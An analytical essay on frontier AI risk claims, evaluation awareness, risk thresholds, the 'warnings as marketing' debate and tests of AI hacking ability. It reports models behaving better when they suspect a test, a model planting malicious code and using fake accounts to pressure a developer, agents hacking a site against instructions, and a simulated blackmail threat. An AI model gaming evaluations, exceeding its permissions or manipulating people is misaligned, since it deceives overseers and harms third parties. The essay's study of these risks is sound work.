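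With a risk of 1% per release, the total must be between 1%, if all the models fail together, and 30%, if no two failures coincide. The formula also assumes the risk stays constant. It might fall as developers learn, or rise as models become more capable and people give them more to do.

A developer that thinks each model adds little risk but the total is large has to take responsibility for some of that total. It can't justify a release just by arguing that the model is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this extra danger "marginal risk" and notes that developers measure it against different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Because the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each release were 10% riskier than the one before, the model after 30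 increases would be about 17 times as risky as the first.

Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's verdict on its biology tests of Mythos 5.2, but he wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. The obvious remedy is a limit on total risk, but no company can enforce one alone. The shared limits OpenAI proposed in November and the legal speed limits Amodei wanted are at least suited to the problem.

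### When a model recognises the test

All of these positions depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is safe. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, makes this harder.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and 95% of safe models pass a test. Then 855 of the 900 safe models pass. If 20 of the unsafe models also pass, 20 of the 875 models that passed are unsafe, so a pass reduces the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 2.3%. But if 90 of the unsafe models pass because they recognise the test and behave well until it is over, 90 of the 945 models that passed are unsafe. The chance is then about 9.5%, so a pass gives the developer almost no evidence that a model is safe.

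Running more tests does not necessarily help. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in a random 1% of tasks, and this one passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could always tell a test from real work, it could pass all 1,000, and the probability would stay at 50%. The paper compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. Like the cars, an AI could behave differently during tests without being conscious or malicious.

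凤凰网 reported that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It was right, but the figure doesn't show that the thought changed what it did. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Test results from a model with that property would be informative even if it suspected a test every time.

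There is some evidence that Anthropic's latest model lacks it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. Ten independent runs would have about a 98% chance of revealing some cheating at the 34% rate (1 − 0.66¹⁰), but only about a 52% chance at the 7% rate. But peralice called the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single test environment, chosen because it had been especially revealing before.

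By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Naming the right purpose and naming a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look less safe than it is.

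A model that treats its situation as a test may also do real damage. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

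Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. "It thought this was only a test" is therefore a poor excuse for bad behaviour in a test, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence regardless.

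Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or the models recognised the evaluation. In the example with 1,000 models, the disagreement is over whether the share of unsafe models that pass is closer to 20% or to 90%. Nobody knows the true figure, and a developer's confidence in its test results ought to depend heavily on that figure.

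*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case, taken from an Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test. Declining seems right when the evaluator has no good way to estimate how awareness of the test affects the model's behavior.

A more constructive response is to find out which tests models can easily recognise and replace them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) released a tool that measures how reliably models recognise tests and how easily each test is recognised. Until such work is further along, any control claim that relies on a model's good behaviour in tests, including the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, should be treated as quite uncertain.

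### How much risk do other industries accept?

Many industries that could kill people set a numerical limit on that risk. The figures for aviation and nuclear power in this table come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

| Field | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| US aviation | No more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
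| UK nuclear power | A member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |
| Medicines | No single number; regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its harms for the people who will take it |
| Frontier AI | No developer had stated a limit combining severity and probability by December 2025 |

The last row comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored almost every developer below 10% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Meta and xAI scored higher. xAI specified a level of harm from misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but did not say what probability of such harm would be intolerable.

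Some of the danger claims imply risks far above these limits. A 10% chance of human extinction within ten years is about 1% a year. Because extinction kills everyone, each person's risk of dying from it would also be about 1% a year, which is 100 times the level considered unacceptable for a British nuclear plant. Even if ten developers contributed equally to this risk, each would be at 10 times that level. A developer that believes such a figure can't claim to meet the nuclear industry's standards.

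Developers say that the benefits of AI justify some risk, much as doctors accept serious side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill. But a patient can usually refuse a drug, and regulators can ask for trials. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people like them. Researchers can't estimate the risk of an AI taking over the world this way, because they can't repeat the test thousands of times.

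The comparison with aviation and nuclear power fails for a similar reason. Engineers can estimate the risk of rare failures from long records of how parts and whole systems behave, and they know what an airliner is for and roughly where it will fly. A general-purpose model has more uses than its developer can list. Unlike an aircraft wing, it may also recognise when it is being tested.

Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that a numerical limit on risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest that companies use such limits to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead. This is sensible, but a company can't tell from a capability threshold alone how much risk it is accepting. It can meet every requirement in its framework without knowing whether the remaining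 risk is one in a million or one in a hundred.

European transport regulators sometimes require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. This standard works if the existing systems are safe enough. It would work badly for AI, because the existing system is a recent model whose risk nobody has measured.

These differences make a limit harder to apply, but they do not justify a looser one. The limits for aircraft and power stations cover accidents that a society can recover and learn from. If extinction is a possible outcome, the tolerable probability should be even lower.

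AI developers have at least been more open about the worst case than the nuclear industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that the nuclear industry always played down the likelihood or the size of its possible catastrophes, though he doesn't mean this as praise for AI companies. AI developers have told the public far more about how bad things could get than about how much of that risk they are willing to take.

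### Where the claims do conflict

The clearest conflict is between saying that no catastrophic risk is acceptable and continuing to build while believing that the risk is high. Altman told the UN Security Council that no such risk is acceptable. Hubinger gave a high estimate of the risk, but he works for a different company, so the two remarks do not show that either man contradicted himself. Altman's remark does conflict with his own company's framework, which accepts some residual risk.

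A developer can resolve this conflict by saying that the risk is unacceptable but would be even higher if the developer stopped. That position is coherent, but it depends on the disputed argument that a careful company makes the race safer. It also changes what the company can tell the public, from "this model is safe enough" to "this situation is unacceptable, but our leaving would make it worse." The second message would be strange in a product launch. Anthropic's separate list of recommendations for the whole industry comes fairly close to it.

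The two claims also conflict if control relies on something that, according to the danger claim, nobody can do. UK AISI writes that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended, and that "alignment is not solved". A developer can agree with this and still release a model that is too weak to do much harm, or one that it can contain.

Astra's Critical rating rules out the first of these arguments as it applies to hacking, and OpenAI's warnings about monitoring and alignment weaken the second. Both claims can still be true, since a partial solution may be enough for one model under close restrictions. But OpenAI will need stronger evidence for each more capable model, and it says this kind of evidence is becoming harder to get.

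Finally, a developer that is very unsure whether its tests work can't be very sure that its model is safe. Suppose a developer estimates from its tests that the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the tests are misleading and the real risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%, which is 50 times the developer's estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the tests are misleading.

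Anthropic followed this logic in September when it raised its risk rating because it was more uncertain. Amodei's later promise that the right choices can make the risks "very small" has to meet the same standard. To justify it, the company would need models that behave well, and would also have to rule out, with great confidence, that they do so only when they suspect a test.

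## Do warnings of danger make AI look more capable than it is?

Many critics regard warnings about AI as a form of advertising. Michael Serazio (2026) summarises the pitch in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". On this view, a product that could end the world must be extremely powerful, so a company that warns about its own product is also telling customers and investors that it works and that the company is ahead of its competitors.

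The argument's vocabulary comes from a 2021 essay on "criti-hype" by Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech. He defined the term as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", according to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He objected to critics who believe a company's inflated claims and then complain that the product is dangerous, without asking whether it works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about the essay, applied the idea to social media and genetics as well as AI. The idea changes slightly when people apply it to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the company is then both the source of the hype and the critic.

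Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, names the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as perhaps the most vocal proponents of this view. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, treats talk of extinction as a scam and today's AI as elaborate autocomplete. Bender told BBC Future that the warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" ("Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", April 2026, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru doubts the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then switch to warning about it. Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling", and Altman himself has spoken of "fear-based marketing".

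These critics are making up to three separate claims:

- The companies do not believe their own warnings.
- Warnings make people think AI is more capable.
- Warnings exaggerate what AI can actually do.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. An executive could issue a warning cynically and turn out to be right, or could be frightened and mislead investors by accident. The claims also need different evidence. Private remarks and decisions that go against a company's interests are some evidence of whether a warning is sincere, experiments can show how audiences react, and only tests of the models can show whether a warning is exaggerated.

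The British author Richard Seymour has moved between these claims. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Seymour wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game, as Phillips reports. In his Jacobin article, he wrote that he did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said. He might think the executives are cynical but the researchers are sincere. But in the article he no longer accuses the people who made that month's most alarming statements of lying, so his argument there relies on the other two claims.

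### Do the companies believe what they say?

Newport argues that if AI companies truly believe their products might cause widespread harm, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop every other developer. In his view, if they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

This argument works better as a criticism of developers' ethics than as evidence that they are insincere. An executive can sincerely think AI is dangerous and still build it, either because they accept the argument that a careful company should or because there is money in it. One reader replied to Newport that fossil fuel companies knew about the grave risks of their business and carried on, although they hid the danger instead of announcing it. So continuing to build AI doesn't show that developers disbelieve their own warnings.

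If the warnings were a sales tactic, companies should issue more of them when they are raising money. The record is mixed. In the autumn of 2024, while Anthropic was trying hard to raise money, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how well things could go with AI. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from the same season, does not mention extinction. Barkett found that both men conceded some risks but fitted them into an optimistic story. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown in the same two weeks that they filed to go public.

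The timing of the 2026 warnings looks suspicious, but they also came after AI models attacked outside companies in July. And companies that need this much capital are nearly always raising money. If a company has a funding round every six months, and a critic counts any warning issued within two months before or after one, then two-thirds of warnings issued at random times would seem to coincide with fundraising.

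A cynic could be right that Altman needed fear to attract money and staff in 2015, no longer needed it in 2024, and needed it again before the share offering. But the timing of his warnings can't count as evidence for this theory if it can explain both warnings before one round of fundraising and cheerfulness before another.

Former staff's accounts so far suggest that people inside the companies are worried in private too. If the companies were insincere, those people should sound calmer in private than in public. When he left, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. Zarkesh, who has also left Anthropic and criticises its strategy, thinks its founders were sincere. Neither man has an obvious reason to protect the company's reputation, although both chose to work there and probably shared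 its outlook when they joined.

The worry is also older than the companies. Swoboda and colleagues trace the idea of recursive self-improvement to the mathematician Irving John Good in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the influential book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Altman had no AI model to sell in February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

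This makes it very unlikely that companies invented the fear for marketing, but they could still have found it useful. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. A warning can help a start-up recruit donors and researchers long before it has customers by making its mission seem important, which is different from making its product seem powerful.

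### How do people react to a warning?

The claim about audiences is the easiest of the three to test, but hardly anyone has tested it directly. No published experiment appears to have measured whether a warning makes people more willing to buy an AI product or invest in its maker.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the closest study in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They gave 97 people in the United States extracts from three articles about the dangers of AI. One article, by Anthropic, described a simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Another 718 people, in four groups, read neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. The table shows how the average answers changed. The first three rows use five-point scales, and the last uses a scale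 from 0 to 1.

| Subject of the questions | Neutral explainers (range across four groups) | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | +0.05 to +0.13 | −0.40 |
| How well safety testing works | +0.13 to +0.27 | −0.32 |
| Whether people may lose control of AI | −0.75 to −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Whether AI will match or replace human workers | −0.01 to +0.02 | 0.00 |

After reading the warnings, people liked AI less and had less faith in safety testing. The questions about testing were different before and after, which alone could have changed the answers. But the other groups answered the same questions and moved in the opposite direction, so the warnings are the more likely cause. Agreement that people may lose control of AI fell in every group, probably because the later questions described more extreme events. It fell least among people who had read the warnings.

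The questions about work come closest to measuring how capable people think AI is. Hou and colleagues found that their data on the combined score for these questions were about seven times as likely if the warnings had no effect as if they had a meaningful effect. But the score mixes questions about ability, such as whether AI will be as good as a human doctor in 10–20 years, with questions about whether people would want an AI doctor, so a reader who came away thinking AI was more capable but less welcome could have the same score as before. The results on the separate questions about AI's ability as a doctor or teacher were inconclusive.

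The experiment therefore doesn't support the advertising argument, but it is too small to refute the argument either. Its participants were also members of the public taking a paid survey. An investor choosing between AI companies may react differently, because a technology that frightens the public can still make money.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of existential risk among people at a Harvard book talk rose from 50% to 70%. They may have come to see AI as more powerful, or only as harder to control. The survey asked about risk, confidence and priorities, so it can't distinguish the two. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective. Getting people to take political action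 isn't the same as selling to them, but the result suggests that extinction is not an especially gripping message.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people credit language models with different mental abilities depending on how the models are presented. However, Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording in the neutral articles made little or no immediate difference. Warnings could plausibly inflate people's idea of AI, but plausibility alone doesn't show that they do.

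Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of existential risk causes hype or investment and reported finding none. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, as such talk became more common. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both increases, because it attracted investors and gave people more to worry about. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, so the paper is not entirely disinterested, but it is right that two things rising together doesn't show that one caused the other. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed that letter, which is just as consistent with investors ignoring it as with investors finding it exciting.

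### Should a warning impress an investor?

An investor should think more highly of a company after a warning only if strong companies issue warnings more often than weak ones. Suppose an investor gives a company a 20% chance of having a leading model. If 60% of companies with leading models issue warnings and 30% of the others do, a warning raises that chance to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.24), or about 33%. If both kinds issue warnings equally often, the chance stays at 20%.

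Anyone can publish a frightening essay. If such essays impressed investors, weak companies would write them too, and investors would learn to ignore them. A warning that comes with test results is harder to copy, so it should be more persuasive, but mostly because of the results.

The advertising argument is also much stronger for warnings about what a model can do than for warnings about what it tends to do. Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, to show how absurd the AI companies' behaviour is. The example is awkward for anyone who thinks that warnings sell, because Ford would be announcing a defect and would sell fewer trucks. Similarly, a company that says its model ignores instructions is telling customers that the product is unreliable, whereas the ability to find unknown security flaws is a skill that many customers would pay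 for. Many of the most prominent warnings of 2026 combined the two kinds.

If warnings helped sales, companies that stay quiet should do worse. Many technology executives stay quiet or dismiss the danger. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and in 2016 Zuckerberg described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. Huang, who runs Nvidia, has compared AI to a microwave oven, and his company's market value grew about eightfold, to $3.4 trillion, in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

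A company can prosper without issuing warnings, but the comparison doesn't show that warnings are useless. Nvidia sells chips to companies that issue warnings, so it could benefit from those warnings without making any itself. Microsoft and Amazon had large, profitable businesses before the AI boom, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade people to fund a technology that barely existed. Comparing start-ups with one another would be fairer, but OpenAI and Anthropic also built some of the best models, which would have attracted money even without warnings.

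Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. Companies evidently don't think fear is the way to sell AI to households. Warnings might still be aimed at investors and governments, who don't learn about AI mainly from commercials.

Warnings can also hurt AI companies. Phillips reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict new safety rules. The bill may never pass, but few companies would want their marketing to lead politicians to propose banning the product. Zuckerberg seems to have seen this problem early. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his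 warnings, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

These drawbacks count against the idea that warnings are simply good for business. They are weaker evidence that the warnings are sincere, because executives might have misjudged the reaction or might expect to do well under the regulation that follows.

### Do the warnings exaggerate?

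A company can exaggerate what its AI can do without saying anything false. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, released in 2023, included an alarming anecdote about the model. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped produce the episode. This omission made the model look more independent and more capable than it was, and the writer Yuval Noah Harari later repeated the story in nearly the same form. Quanta Magazine suggests that a company might volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy", but that motive is speculation.

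This is also the sort of case Vinsel originally had in mind, because an outside critic spread a company's account without the details that would have deflated it. It shows that an outsider's concern can depend on a developer's own account. This matters because defenders of the warnings often answer the advertising argument by saying that independent scientists share the concern. Many do, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible and who left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. But if an independent scientist is worried because of something in a developer's system card, that worry rests on the same evidence as the developer's warning.

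Independent views are more valuable when people have their own evidence. Phillips cites Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about AI's danger to banks' infrastructure, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Bailey's knowledge of how banks can fail doesn't come from AI companies, and the institute tests models itself. Phillips argues that someone who finds extinction implausible can still conclude from such evidence that AI is more dangerous than believers in criti-hype think.

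*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that they disagreed sharply about the risk of extinction and that those least familiar with AI safety worried least. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Some researchers outside the companies share the fear, so it isn't just something the companies made up.

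Bender and Hanna think the warnings are exaggerated because language models only piece together patterns of words without understanding them. Even if that is a fair account of how a model works, it doesn't settle what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's tests supported GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. Banks and hospitals would need to defend themselves against a program that can break into well-protected networks, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

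Seymour's objection is more careful. He accepts that researchers can often predict a model's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals, but he thinks that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. In his view, people who warn of extinction start by talking this way for convenience, then slip into treating the goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

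Seymour is right that "the model acts as if it wants this" does not prove that it wants anything. But a thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house without wanting to. Safety depends on whether a model will keep acting as if it had a goal when it meets a new obstacle, including a person who tries to stop it. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face had been told not to access the web, as Phillips notes. That is some evidence that goal-like behaviour can continue despite conflicting instructions. Seymour can still reasonably doubt that the agents would develop the ambitions an extinction scenario requires, since the incident is not evidence of that.

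Phillips accepts that people have good reasons to be suspicious. Silicon Valley promised a great deal from cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of disaster, such as tiny robots turning the planet into "grey goo", did not come true. But a real danger can follow false alarms, as it does in the story of the boy who cried wolf. People should demand better evidence for the next warning after a history of false alarms, but they still have to look at that evidence when it arrives.

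The charge of insincerity is the weakest of the three claims, since the people best placed to expose a bluff keep saying that the warnings are sincere. The charge of exaggeration is true of some warnings and false of others, so nobody can settle it for the whole industry at once. The claim about audiences is plausible but unproven, and it is most convincing when a company announces a dangerous capability to potential customers. Serazio's version of the argument depends only on the claim about audiences, since he thinks that the risks can be real and that the warnings are still part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

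## What happened when claims of danger were tested?

OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each announced a language model but held it back because they feared what people would do with it. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, and Anthropic released a model of the same class after nine weeks. OpenAI's fears were mostly misplaced. Anthropic's main claims have held up much better, though outsiders have had trouble checking some of them.

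### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue almost any text in a plausible style. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and withheld the largest, which had about 1.5 billion.

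*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly badly to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only possible motive was to get media attention. Critics were therefore already calling such warnings advertising more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

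OpenAI published larger versions in stages, one with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. This gave it time to study risks and benefits before each release, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Meanwhile, four outside research organisations studied the models, including the unreleased one.

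OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell University study judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had helped to choose the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for any of four ideologies.

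Detecting such text was also hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but it thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. The difference matters because most text is human-written. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it flags 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so only 16% of the flagged articles are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% would be machine-written.

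GPT-2 could help people write convincing propaganda that detectors could not reliably catch, but hardly anyone seems to have used it that way. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing, and admitted that it could not know about every threat. But the 774-million-parameter version had been public since August, and readers rated its text almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91). If the full model were going to cause a wave of propaganda, the smaller one would probably have started it already.

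OpenAI's caution probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse. By August 2019 it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, so a well-funded propagandist could have done the same. But none of these groups had yet published a model as large as OpenAI's biggest one, and a few had openly copied its staged approach, so people without the skill to train a model had to wait until OpenAI released the full version that November. Even after that release, Altman came to see the fear as misplaced. OpenAI was broadly right about what GPT-2 could do but overestimated how much harm would follow.

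### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, after a data leak revealed the model's existence in March. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.

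Finding a flaw is a different skill from building an exploit, which is a working way to use the flaw against someone. Anthropic's researchers were most worried about exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits and combine these into a complete attack.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access to check important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project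 Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project added about 150 organisations on June 2.

On the Core Memory podcast, Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". He had something of a point, because the credits also gave some of the world's largest technology buyers a free trial of a product they would later have to pay for. But Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and OpenAI has since taken much the same approach, so his criticism would apply to it too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives only approved security specialists the version of that model with fewer restrictions on hacking.

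### What the published evidence left out

Anthropic published technical details for only some of the flaws, ones that software makers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Anthropic can use the hash to prove later that it already had the document in April, without revealing the contents to attackers now. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't use a hash to check whether a flaw is real.

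In the announcement, Anthropic also didn't say what share of the reported flaws turned out not to be flaws, or how many of the same flaws an older model would have found for the same money. Without those figures, "thousands" is hard to interpret. If a tool produces 10,000 reports, software makers might have 9,000 real flaws to fix, or only 1,000 and 9,000 wasted investigations.

In June, the research group Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks, or standard tests, which mostly measure exploit-building. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 2 to 3 months ahead. The 90% confidence interval for Mythos Preview is 3 to 13 months, so it was very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

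Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, so older models might have found many of them with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small models anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is a real challenge to Anthropic's claim, though recognising a flaw is easier when its rough location is already known.

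The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, had already tried several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Four out of five of the model's reports on curl were wrong, perhaps mostly because curl had few flaws left. If a tool finds every real flaw but also raises four false alarms per project, 80% of its reports will be wrong in a project with one flaw, and about 4% in a project with 100. The curl maintainers and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, both thought that the model raised few false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to an elite security researcher but said it had not found any new kinds of flaw.

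Specialists had good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a huge advance at finding flaws. Their doubts apply much less to the exploits it wrote, which had worried Anthropic's researchers most.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AISI ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's figures. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

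AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimated would require about 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

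Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. But attackers can often try again, and at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems.

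That limit lasted about a month, until a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges in May, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak route for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

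AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
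| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

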